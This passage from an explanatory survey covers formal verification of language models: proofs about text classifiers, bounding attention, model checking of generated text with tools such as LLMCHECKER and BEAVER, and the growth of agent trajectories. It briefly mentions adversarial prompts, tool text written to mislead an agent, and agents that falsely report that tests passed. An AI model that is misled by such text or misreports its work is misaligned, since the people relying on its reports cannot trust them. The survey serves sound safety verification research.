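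Bollig similarly argues that if we could write down what makes a picture show a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network. A program that always decided correctly whether a text asks about robots would itself be the perfect classifier. Researchers therefore prove something about a set they can describe, then try to find out how closely it matches the set they care about.

### Boxes around sentences

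In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) describe such a set with boxes, much like the ones for ACAS Xu. They contributed a benchmark based on this method to VNN-COMP in 2024. It returned in 2026 as safeNLP, the large benchmark of small text classifiers mentioned earlier.

They used two collections of sentences. One has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, or might be asking, whether the other party is a robot. The other has 2,917 medical and non-medical questions, which its creators collected from Reddit. The method works as follows:

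1. Take a sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Generate variants of it. Simple programs add typing errors, delete or repeat words, or change their order. A language model rephrases the whole sentence.
3. Convert every variant to an embedding, the vector of numbers by which a network represents a text. The network that does this is Sentence-BERT, which has 22 million parameters, and the classifier receives 30 numbers per sentence.
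4. Draw a box around the embeddings. If v_ij is the j-th number for variant i, the limits of the box in dimension j are

a_j = min_i v_ij and b_j = max_i v_ij

5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right answer at every point in the box.

In two dimensions, three variants at (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9) would give a box from 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction and 0.5 to 0.9 in the other. (Casadio and colleagues first rotate the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the sentences vary most, which makes the boxes tighter.)

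With 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, the classifier has at most about 2 × 10^29 activation patterns (own calculation). But few neurons can switch inside a small box of inputs, and the best verifiers can easily verify networks of this size.

The proof covers only the classifier, which takes Sentence-BERT's output as its input. The classifier has 4,226 parameters, about 0.02% of the total in the whole system (own calculation). The proof doesn't establish where Sentence-BERT will place an untested sentence, so a new paraphrase may land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

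The box also contains infinitely many points that match no sentence. A 30-dimensional box drawn around only seven sentences has 2^30 corners, over a billion. If the classifier is wrong at a point that matches no sentence, the proof fails, although no user could trigger the error. Since nobody can run Sentence-BERT backwards, nobody can list the sentences that a box does contain. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions of numbers and the meaning of sentences the embedding gap.

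A tighter shape than the box wouldn't necessarily be better. The tightest convex shape around seven points has at most six dimensions, so in a 30-dimensional space it has no thickness in the other 24, and a new sentence would almost never fall inside it. The box is useful only because it covers more than the sentences used to build it.

### Measuring the embedding gap

To measure the gap, Casadio and colleagues generated thousands of further variants and counted how many fell inside the boxes. They compared this with the share of boxes for which the verifier ERAN could prove the classifier correct. ERAN computes bounds and may fail to prove properties that are true. The next table gives both figures for a classifier with ordinary training.

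| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around each sentence's variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box around the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

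A high share of the proofs succeed for the smallest cubes, but for medical questions these cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 variants, so the proofs covered almost nothing that a user might type. Making each cube ten times as wide multiplies its volume by 10^30, and most of the proofs then fail.

The boxes around variants are about as large as the wider cubes, but they fit the sentences better, and both figures improve. Changing the training and the verifier raises the share of proofs further. Marabou, a complete verifier developed from Reluplex, proved 11.69% of the boxes for robot questions and 61.57% of those for medical questions. Training the classifier on the worst points in such boxes raised these figures to 45.12% and 82.24%. With the same retrained classifier and medical boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41%. Many of the failures on medical questions therefore came from the verifier or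 the training rather than the boxes.

The figures for variants are less encouraging than they look, because the 47.67% counts new sentences inside any box, verified or not. Casadio and colleagues describe these sentences as inside verified boxes, but Marabou verified fewer than half of the boxes, even after the special training.

A second experiment counts only the boxes that Marabou proved. It mixes typing errors, word changes and paraphrases from Vicuna, an open chatbot. Marabou proved the best classifier correct on 21.89% of the boxes for robot questions, and those boxes contained 21.65% of the variants. For medical questions, the figures were 73.47% and 70.6%. The percentages in each pair are probably so close because the variants counted are the same ones that defined the boxes, since the totals match exactly. A variant always lies inside a box drawn around it, so this experiment gives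 little evidence about what real users would write.

The opposite error is a box that contains a sentence with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues found at most three such boxes out of 3,400 for robot questions, and none for medical ones. One of the sentences was "You a chump", a shortened form of "Are you a chump?" The rate is low, but it depends on which unrelated sentences were collected and altered.

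The variants may also have the wrong meaning. Two people checked 290 of them. For Vicuna's paraphrases in the robot collection, one judged that 20% no longer belonged in the original category, and the other put it at 24%. Sometimes the chatbot misunderstood its task, as when it turned the query "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" The two people also often disagreed about which variants had changed category, with an agreement score of only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Better geometry would not resolve disagreements about whether a sentence asks about robots.

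Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad paraphrases automatically by dropping those whose embeddings pointed in a very different direction from the original's. This raised both the share of proofs and the share of variants covered. However, the filter relies on the embedding model to judge similarity of meaning, and that model is itself in doubt.

They propose putting a verified classifier in front of a large language model, so that questions about robots or medicine go to a simple program with fixed answers. This is a sensible use of a network small enough to verify, but it isn't clear how much the proofs contribute. The chatbot could achieve the same guarantee without any proof about a network by sending every sentence that lands in one of the boxes to the simple program. The classifier is useful mainly because it catches many questions outside the boxes, where nothing has been proved.

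### Lists of allowed words

Word substitution avoids the problem of unknown sentences by listing the alternatives that may replace each word in a text. The domain is every combination of original and replacement words, and the classifier must give the same answer for all of them. If a text has 30 words with eight alternatives each, there are nine choices per position and 9^30 variants, or about 4 × 10^28 (own calculation).

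If a classifier only adds up a score for each word, a program can find the worst variant exactly by picking the worst of the nine words at each position, which takes 270 look-ups. This method fails for a neural network, because the effect of one word depends on the others. A verifier can instead record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the nine word vectors at each position, then pass these intervals through the network as it would for an image. The intervals contain all 4 × 10^28 variants, along with many vectors that match no word.

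The proof also covers the embedding step, unlike in safeNLP. Each word's vector comes from a fixed table, so the vectors for every permitted text lie within the intervals.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to have tight interval bounds over such substitutions. On film reviews, these classifiers were still right 75% of the time when an attacker chose the words, compared with 8% for classifiers with ordinary training. The attacker searched for bad combinations and could miss some, so sound bounds can certify at most 75% of the reviews. The networks were small, with around 100,000 parameters according to Casadio and colleagues.

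A list of synonyms doesn't define meaning. Replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another, so a classifier that gives the same answer for both versions may be wrong. The list also misses rewordings that change the number of words. No sequence of one-for-one replacements turns "Are you a robot?", which has four words, into "Am I speaking with a person?", which has six.

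Still, people can read a list, unlike a box in embedding space. They can strike out bad alternatives, argue about the rest, and see exactly which texts the proof covers.

Some properties can be defined without synonyms. Casadio and colleagues describe work by Welbl and others on the requirement that a classifier not become more confident when words are deleted from its input. A 30-word text has 2^30 subsets of words to delete, about a billion, and nobody needs to decide what any of them mean. Fairness can also be defined formally, for example as the requirement that a decision not depend on a sensitive attribute. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to produce fairness certificates for language models. But its method starts from a chosen distance around an embedded input, so someone must still show that this distance captures the changes that matter.

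### Why attention is hard to bound

Most recent language models are transformers, and their central operation, attention, is harder to bound than a ReLU layer. Attention lets a network combine information from different positions in a text. For each token, the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query q with the key k_j of every token j it may look at, and then averages their values v_j:

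score_j = q · k_j

weight_j = e^(score_j) / Σ_i e^(score_i)

output = Σ_j weight_j × v_j

The second line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies each input by a fixed number from its training. In attention it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text. Consider the product xy when x and y each lie between −1 and 1. One valid linear upper bound is

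xy ≤ x − y + 1

At x = y = 0 the true product is 0, but the bound allows 1. A score may be the sum of dozens of such products, so these errors accumulate.

Splitting into cases also works less well than for ReLU neurons, because the product of x and y stays curved on even the smallest pieces. Halving the ranges of x and y cuts the bound's largest error to a quarter, but repeated halving never eliminates it.

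Softmax makes interval bounds even looser because they treat each weight separately, although the weights must add up to 1. Suppose two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both values are 10, the output is always 10, but interval bounds allow anything from about 2.4 to 17.6 (own calculations). The next layer's bounds are then computed from this wider range.

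Researchers have developed special bounds for both operations. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two kinds of linear bounds with adjustable parameters for the products. Zonotopes also help, but with either approach the errors still pass through every later layer. Casadio and colleagues note that plain intervals typically can't prove anything useful about networks with more than ten layers. Even the smallest GPT-2 has twelve blocks, each with several layers.

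### How large a transformer can be

The vision transformers at VNN-COMP 2026 have only about 70,000 parameters each, and the winning tool still failed to settle many of the queries about them. Casadio and colleagues list earlier proofs for text transformers with around a million parameters, but those proofs covered small changes to word embeddings, not paraphrases.

Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard implementations must fit the network's weights and all the coefficients of its bounds on one graphics card. GPT-2's smallest version represents each token by 768 numbers, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes 786,432 numbers. Storing a coefficient for every pair of inputs and outputs of one block would need about 2.5 terabytes (own calculation), while the largest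 cards at VNN-COMP had 24 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divide the work among several cards using two methods from the training of large models, which relieves the memory shortage but doesn't tighten the bounds.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks on much larger networks, including the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The checks test whether the model's highest-scoring next token stays the same when the vectors that represent the text shift slightly. Calculating how all 50,257 token scores respond to the shift would take too much computation, so the method builds detailed bounds for only some of them.

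However, these checks are not proofs in the usual sense, because the method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor chosen by testing. With a factor of 1.5, some results were unsound. With a factor of 2, there were no unsound results in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share of cases certified at one size of shift fell from 54% to 40%. These tests are good evidence for a factor of 2, but it could still fail in the next test. A sound verifier needs an argument that its error estimate is always large enough.

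The permitted shift at that setting was 0.002, which is probably too small for any token's vector to reach another's. If so, each certificate covers one real text and infinitely many points that correspond to no text, like the smallest cubes around Casadio's sentences.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA's zonotopes to language models, which gives up completeness. Randomised smoothing gives up certainty as well. It makes thousands of randomly altered copies of a text, runs the classifier on each and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, it can be shown statistically that small changes to the text probably can't reverse the vote. Because the method only needs to run the network, it works at any size, and Casadio and colleagues list a transformer with about a billion parameters. But each certificate has a 0.1% to 5% chance of being wrong in the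 settings they list, and it applies to the majority vote, not the original classifier.

### Texts of any length

A transformer encoder reads a whole text and returns a verdict. Theorists often study these encoders without limiting the length of the text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that, for the encoders commonly used to study what transformers can express, it is undecidable whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every such encoder, however long it runs.

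The reason is similar to the one for neural controllers in a feedback loop with no limit on the number of steps. An encoder runs only once, but its input can be any length, so a text can spell out the full history of a computation. The encoder only has to check that each step follows from the one before. It accepts some text exactly when the computation eventually stops.

This argument requires the encoder to find particular positions in texts of any length, and fixed-width arithmetic prevents that. Suppose a computer rounds every attention weight to the nearest thousandth. If an encoder spreads its attention equally over 3,000 tokens, each weight should be 1/3,000, which rounds to zero, and the encoder loses the information from those tokens. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the question becomes decidable when the encoder uses fixed-width arithmetic, though some versions are still NEXP-hard.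 They prove that other versions are in NEXP.

Real language models have fixed precision and a maximum length, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to them directly. But the result does rule out a general method that would let a verifier ignore the length of the text.

### A task with a complete definition

Transformers are much easier to verify if the task has a small, closed domain. Suppose a transformer takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a three-line program gives the right answer for each. A computer can therefore run the network on every input and measure its exact accuracy. This is a complete proof and requires no understanding of how the network works. With ten numbers, there would be 64^10 inputs, or about 10^18 (own calculation).

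*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies how to shorten such proofs for small transformers that find the largest number in their input. Mechanistic interpretability means working out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. If researchers find that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, they could group inputs in the proof by their largest number, last number and one competing number, and assume the worst case for everything else. That leaves at most 64^3 = 262,144 groups (own calculation), and longer inputs hardly change this.

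The resulting bound is looser, because the worst cases assumed for different parts of the network may never occur for the same input. The proof therefore has to allow for errors that the network doesn't make. It might guarantee, say, 90% accuracy for a network that is right 99.9% of the time.

The study tested 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. This suggests a way to avoid enumeration without a faster verifier, but a person or a program must still explain each network. The explanations are also never quite exact. They leave small errors in each part of the network, with no pattern that a short proof could exploit, so the proof must assume that the errors all push in the same direction. The study identifies the accumulation of these errors as a main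 obstacle to compact proofs.

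## One generated text as a Markov chain: model checking a language model's output

Nobody can say exactly which texts a proof about a text classifier should cover. One way to avoid this problem is to fix a single prompt and check what a language model may write in reply. There is then only one input, and running the model gives the probability of each possible next token. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling.

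### The tree of possible answers

The possible answers form a tree. Each node is the text so far, and each edge adds one token and is labeled with that token's probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along its path.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which a model is asked to list the files in a folder and responds with a command. The first token is "ls" (list files) with probability 0.60 or "rm" (delete files) with probability 0.12. After "ls", the model adds the option "-la" with probability 0.60 and then stops with probability 0.83. The answer "ls -la" therefore has probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.83, or about 0.30.

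To find the probability of a bad answer, a program could label every complete answer as acceptable or not and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. This works for the toy model. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. Even with only ten candidates at each step, there would be 10^20 texts, which would take about 3,200 years to label at a billion a second (own calculations). Storing visited states, as a model checker does, doesn't help because the branches never merge, so no state is reached twice.

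A bad answer is nearly always possible. The softmax function gives every token a positive probability, so the model can produce any text up to its maximum length unless the sampling step discards unlikely tokens or rounding turns some probabilities into zero. The property "always not bad" is therefore false for almost every language model, and it is more useful to ask how probable a bad answer is.

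### A finite chain that nobody can list

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that any language model of this kind is a Markov chain, because the probabilities of its next state depend only on its current one. Suppose it has T tokens to choose from and can read at most K of them at once. Its states are all the texts of one to K tokens, so there are

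T + T² + … + T^K

of them, which is on the order of T^K. Each step appends a token. Once the text has K tokens, each step also drops the oldest one.

With two possible tokens and a maximum length of three tokens, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts, and each is a state. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on a sequence of zeros and ones, ran it on all 14 texts, and wrote out the full table of transition probabilities. They calculate that the same kind of table for GPT-3 would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries.

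Because the chain is finite, they can prove facts about it without listing it. For example, it has a unique stationary distribution, which means that if the model generates text forever, the probability of each state settles at a fixed value, whatever the prompt was. After n tokens, the difference from this value is at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full-length text to another in K steps.

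This bound isn't much use for a real model. There are T^K full-length texts, and the probabilities of reaching them add up to 1, so ε can't be larger than 1/T^K. For GPT-3, the bound would stay close to 1 until the model had generated more than 10^9600 tokens (own calculation). The result also concerns endless text, but someone checking a chatbot wants to know about answers that stop after a few sentences.

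### LLMCHECKER: keeping only the likely tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a small part of the tree and gives it to a model checker. (Gross earlier worked on COOL-MC, which does something similar for neural policies.) Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities to temporal properties such as "always" and "at some moment". For example, P≥0.99 (G ¬bad) means that a run avoids every bad state with probability at least 0.99, while P=? (F bad) is a query for the probability of ever reaching one.

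Their tool, LLMCHECKER, works as follows:

1. The user supplies the start of a text, a maximum number L of new tokens, and a program that gives every text a whole-number score. For instance, the score might be positive if the text leans towards male terms and negative if it leans towards female ones.
2. The tool runs the language model on the current text and sorts the possible next tokens by probability. It keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has kept k tokens.
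3. Each kept token leads to a new state, which records the step number, the text's score and a unique identification number. Without this number, the checker would merge different texts that have the same score.
4. The rest of the probability goes to an extra state in which the run ends.
5. The tool repeats steps 2 to 4 for every new text until it has added L tokens.
6. The model checker Storm computes the probability of the property.

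In the toy example, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, the tool would keep "ls", "echo" and "rm", whose probabilities add up to 0.87, and assign the remaining 0.13 to the extra state.

Gross and colleagues chose this rule because a few tokens usually carry most of the probability. They ran several models on 153 prompts and found that for Google's Gemma models, the three most likely tokens carried over 90% of the probability on average. Llama 2 spread its probability more widely. Even when the average is high, many tokens can be about equally likely at individual steps, so the tool needs the limit k as well as α.

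They tested six models on four short openings. The next table gives some of the results.

| Opening | Model | α, k, L | Property | States | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | Gemma-2B | 0.8, 15, 5 | Leans male | 16,913 | 0.0020 |
| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | Leans male | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | Leans female | 260,351 | 0.0030 |
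| "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-2B | 0.9, 5, 5 | Close to protected text | 1,843 | 0.06 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 5 | Close to protected text | 1,823 | 0.33 |
| "The exam was" | Llama-2-7B | 0.9, 5, 4 | Clearly positive | 690 | 0.01 |
| "The exam was" | Llama-2-7B | 0.9, 5, 4 | Clearly negative | 768 | 0.003 |
| "Our story" | Gemma-2B | 0.6, 3, 10 | Always readable | 3,906 | 0.0158 |

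The texts are very short, but the larger checks still took a long time. For Mistral, encoding the chain took over six hours, and building and checking it for one property took about seven more.

Gross and colleagues conclude that four of the models lean male. They also found that using "athlete" or "champ" in the opening led to male-leaning text more often than using "contestant" or "jock". They describe Llama 2's text about the exam as predominantly negative, but in their results clearly positive text is about three times as probable as clearly negative text.

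One comparison shows what the limit k does. Lowering it from 32,000 to 9 for Gemma-2B cut the number of states from 9,637 to 499, and the probability of male-leaning text fell from 0.005 to 0.004. (Gross and colleagues give the length here as two tokens. But with α = 1 and k = 9 they report 911 states, which is exactly the number for three tokens, so the other lengths may also be one too low.)

### What happens to the lost probability

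If the tool keeps at least α of the probability at every step, it keeps at least α^L after L steps. With α = 0.95, this guarantees only 0.95^50, or about 8% of the probability, after 50 tokens. The settings in the table guarantee 33% for the player texts, 59% for "Lolita" and 0.6% for "Our story" (own calculations). The tool often keeps more than α, because the last token it adds can take the total well past the threshold. It can also keep less if it reaches the limit k first.

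LLMCHECKER doesn't rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens to add up to 1, so every kept text has the same probability as in the real model. Its result for "at some moment, bad" is therefore a lower bound on the real model's probability. In this setting, at least 3.65% of the texts Mistral produces are male-leaning, as measured by the scoring program.

A result of zero is much weaker. It shows that no kept text has the property, but one of the discarded texts might.

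Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Gemma-7B came close to the protected text with probability 0.33 and Gemma-2B with probability 0.06. But the tool may have discarded up to 41% of Gemma-2B's total probability even if it never reached the limit k, so the true figure for Gemma-2B could be as high as 0.47 (own calculation). These results therefore don't prove that the larger model copies more, though it probably does.

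The readability result is even harder to interpret. If the tool treats discarded text as unreadable, the probability that a text is always readable can't exceed the share of probability that the tool kept. Gemma-2B's score of 0.0158 could then mostly reflect how much probability the tool kept rather than how readable the model's text is.

All of this would be easier to judge with an upper bound:

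kept probability of the property ≤ true probability ≤ kept probability of the property + lost probability

The chain's extra states already contain the lost probability, so one more query would have computed it. Gross and two colleagues don't report it, but they do in a later paper.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) discard tokens with a probability below 0.5% and texts with a probability below one in 10,000, and stop after 20 tokens. They first checked a small GPT-2-style model that plans how to manufacture a part. Its vocabulary has only 53 tokens, and its prompts are drawn from only 7,840 possible part descriptions, so even the prompts can be listed in full.

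For the version trained on 70% of the data, the chains had 18 states on average, and the probability of a complete, well-formed plan was between 0.974 and 1. For the version trained on 1% of the data, the cuts removed 86% of the probability, which left an interval from 0.128 to 0.991. In a sample of 50 inputs, five rounds of restoring the most important discarded branches reduced the median loss only from 92.9% to 91.9%. The bounds are therefore almost useless unless the model puts nearly all its probability on a few possible outputs.

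Spieker and colleagues' second model writes molecules as strings of characters and has a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The average chain had 13,150 states and took about eight minutes to build. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the kept part of the tree contained no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, complete strings had an average probability of 0.248, and valid molecules 0.084. Spieker and colleagues attribute the width of the bounds mainly to the 20-token limit, but this limit accounted for 1.8% of the probability on average. For the 90 prompts, at least 71% of the probability must have been lost in other ways (own calculation).

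### Searching the most probable texts first

BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues developed, also computes bounds on both sides, but it chooses more carefully which branches to explore. It always takes the most probable text that it hasn't dealt with yet. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the language model once to get all the possible next tokens. If it is finished, a separate program called an oracle labels it acceptable or unacceptable. At any moment,

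lower bound = total probability of answers labelled acceptable

upper bound = 1 − total probability of answers labelled unacceptable

The true probability of an acceptable answer lies between the two bounds, however early the search stops. In the file-listing example, the oracle rejects any answer that contains "rm" or either of two other forbidden strings. After eight runs of the model, every remaining text has a probability below 0.08, and the bounds are 0.58 and 0.91. If BEAVER can reject an answer as soon as a forbidden string appears, it needs three fewer runs and the upper bound falls to 0.83.

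The search is manageable because few texts can be probable. The probabilities of all texts of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can each have a probability above 0.001. For answers of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore has to expand fewer than 32,000 texts to reach this threshold, although a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a typical size today, has about 10^166 possible texts of 32 tokens (own calculations). Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one text at a time can reach the threshold with fewer runs of the model.

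The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions designed to provoke bad answers, so the results don't describe ordinary use. A prompt was classed as "safe" if the probability of an acceptable answer was at least 90%, "risky" if it was lower, and "open" if the bounds on that probability couldn't settle the question.

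| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. BEAVER left 46% of the code cases and 21% of the toxic-text cases undecided (own calculations), even though the answers had at most 32 tokens.

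On toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling. That method added up the exact probabilities of the different answers it drew, so repeated answers contributed nothing. Ordinary sampling instead counts how often bad answers occur and gives a result with, say, 95% confidence. For Gemma-3-12B, the upper bound on acceptable answers averaged 0.317. If 6 of 20 sampled answers were acceptable, the usual 95% interval would run from 0.12 to 0.54, which is easily low enough to call the prompt risky. Drawing 20 answers of 32 tokens takes 640 runs of the model, and BEAVER needed 595 on average (the interval and the 640 runs are own calculations), so BEAVER's main advantage here is certainty rather than speed.

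Sampling works less well for rare events. After 1,000 acceptable answers in a row, the same kind of interval still allows a bad-answer probability of up to 0.37% (own calculation). *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches the tree for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, even if the search is guided by guesswork, because unexplored branches can only add to it.

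In their tests, the method usually found harmful answers, while simple sampling with the same budget found none. Its lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer were only about 1.3 in a million at most. Since almost every text is possible anyway, the main benefit is probably that developers can see the harmful answers and train the model against them. Wadhwa and colleagues object in a revised version of their paper that a lower bound on harm can never show that a model is safe.

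### Longer answers

BEAVER's results depend on some answers being fairly probable. If no token ever has a probability above 0.9, every text of 66 or more tokens has a probability below 0.001 (own calculation), so a search with that threshold never reaches the end of an answer that long. Such answers therefore add nothing to the lower bound. The upper bound can still fall, but only if the oracle can reject unfinished texts. Making the threshold ten times smaller extends the search by only about 22 tokens and can require ten times as many runs of the model. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search space explodes as answers get longer.

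Their test of reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, shows one way to handle longer texts. They sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and computed bounds only for the short answer that followed each chain. In one model, 80 of the 164 chains that drafted secure code led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky, and in the other, 11 of 49 did. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed these risks. The bounds are certain only for the sampled chains, so any conclusion about other chains is statistical.

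The bounds also apply to only one way of sampling. Changing the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, changes every probability in the tree. For Spieker and colleagues' best planning models, almost every input met the required 90% probability of a correctly ordered plan at temperatures up to 1, but far fewer did at 1.3.

### Deciding which texts are bad

Every method in this section needs a program or a person to label the texts. The options Nazeri and colleagues give are a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier and human moderators. A word list is predictable but crude. The one in the file-listing example would reject the answer "Never use rm here" and accept a command that deletes files another way.

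For toxic text, Wadhwa and colleagues used a classifier called Detoxify, and rejected an answer as soon as its toxicity score reached 0.5. What BEAVER proves is therefore a claim about Detoxify's scores. Its relation to real harm is

P(harmful) ≤ P(flagged) + P(harmful but not flagged)

A verifier can bound the first term on the right, but the second depends on the classifier's mistakes on this model's answers. Suppose a verifier proves that the classifier flags at most 1% of answers, and the classifier caught 95% of harmful texts in earlier tests. If it also catches 95% of this model's harmful answers, at most about 1.05% of all answers are harmful. But if it misses all of this model's harmful answers, the proof puts no limit on their share (own calculations). Proving that the classifier is right would require a formal definition of harmful text, which nobody has.

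Wadhwa and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same oracles, so unreliable oracles would undermine all testing. This is true, but a reader may trust a proof more than a benchmark score, and the proof doesn't make the oracle more reliable.

Some properties avoid the problem because a simple program can check them exactly. BEAVER's privacy test looks for any of 3,294 known email addresses. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) covers another such property, whether a model reproduces a given passage with only a few differences. The search can discard any branch that already differs from the passage in too many places, since later tokens can't remove those differences. This can tighten the upper bound, which in the basic version of the method is often too loose to be useful. As with LLMCHECKER, a lower bound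 of zero doesn't prove that the model can't reproduce the passage.

Honesty, at the other extreme, can't be judged from the answer alone, which is all that BEAVER's oracle receives. The sentence "All the tests passed" can be true on one occasion and false on another, so to label it correctly, an oracle would also need a reliable record of what happened. Even that might not be enough, because a false statement can be an honest mistake.

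## Language-model agents with tools: the growth of possible trajectories

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are programs that search the web, edit files, run code or send messages, and it keeps a record of what they return. This record gives a verifier better evidence. If the agent runs a program's tests, for example, the verifier can check the results instead of relying on the agent's report that they passed. But the verifier also has much more to cover, because each reply is only one step in a run that may take hundreds.

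The agent works in a loop:

1. The language model reads the history, which contains its instructions, the user's request and everything that has happened so far.
2. It writes an action, usually a tool call.
3. The tool runs and returns some text.
4. The surrounding program adds the action and the returned text to the history, and the loop starts again.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines an agent's state as its history of interactions and an action as a sequence of tokens. This definition is natural because the model can react to anything in the history, but it makes exhaustive checking infeasible for all but the shortest runs.

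### Where the branches come from

Runs can diverge because of sampling, tool arguments, tool results and memory.

Sampling means that the same history can lead to different actions. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that this randomness extends to the order of the work. An agent summarising several web pages may fetch the first one twice, skip another or stop early, whereas an ordinary program loop would fetch each page once. However, sampling may not matter much in practice, since *Proxy Confidence* (2026) describes the leading deployed agents as nearly deterministic, so repeated runs on the same input mostly agree.

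Tool arguments add more branches. A payment tool that takes an eight-digit account number and an amount below 10,000.00 accepts 10^14 different calls (own calculation), and a search tool accepts any text.

Tool results depend on the outside world. A command may succeed, fail or time out. A web page or an email can contain almost anything, including text that someone wrote to mislead the agent.

Memory keeps runs with different histories in different states, though it doesn't add a choice at any particular step. Two runs may have produced the same files and still be in different states, because memory records the steps that led there and the agent may act differently as a result. Some agents also carry notes from one run to the next, so even their starting states vary.

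### A deliberately small count

Suppose an agent has only ten possible actions, with no arguments, and each has three possible outcomes. Every step then has 30 continuations, and a run of 20 steps has

30^20 ≈ 3.5 × 10^29

possible trajectories. Checking a billion of them a second would take about 11 trillion years (own calculation).

Storing visited states doesn't help, because each complete history is a different state and the checker would have to store about 3.6 × 10^29 states. A few histories would become identical if the surrounding program shortened or summarised old history, but someone would have to show which ones.

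If the agent chose its actions by looking only at ten yes/no facts about the world, a laptop could check every state and transition. There would be at most 1,024 states and 30,720 transitions, however long the agent ran (own calculation).

Real tasks are larger than this example. Dantas and colleagues say that long tasks, such as software engineering, take 50 to 500 actions or more. With 30 continuations per step, a 100-step task has about 5 × 10^147 possible trajectories (own calculation).

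Several agents working together make the problem worse. Two agents that take 20 steps each can interleave their steps in about 1.4 × 10^11 orders (own calculation), not counting the different choices each agent could make. Dantas and colleagues also cite a proof that no algorithm can always decide what a group of agents can bring about if the agents remember everything but can't see each other's full state. Language-model agents are usually in this situation, but the proof, like the one for feedback loops without a step limit, doesn't apply to systems with a fixed maximum memory.

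### Checking a model that forgets

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) make exhaustive checking possible by removing the agent's memory. They extend COOL-MC, the tool that checks neural policies in finite worlds, so that a language model can choose the actions.

The user describes the task in PRISM's modelling language, as a list of states, actions and probabilities. One program turns each state into a prompt, and another reads an action from the language model's reply. As with a neural policy, the tool builds only the states that the language model's choices can reach, and Storm computes the probability that something bad happens.

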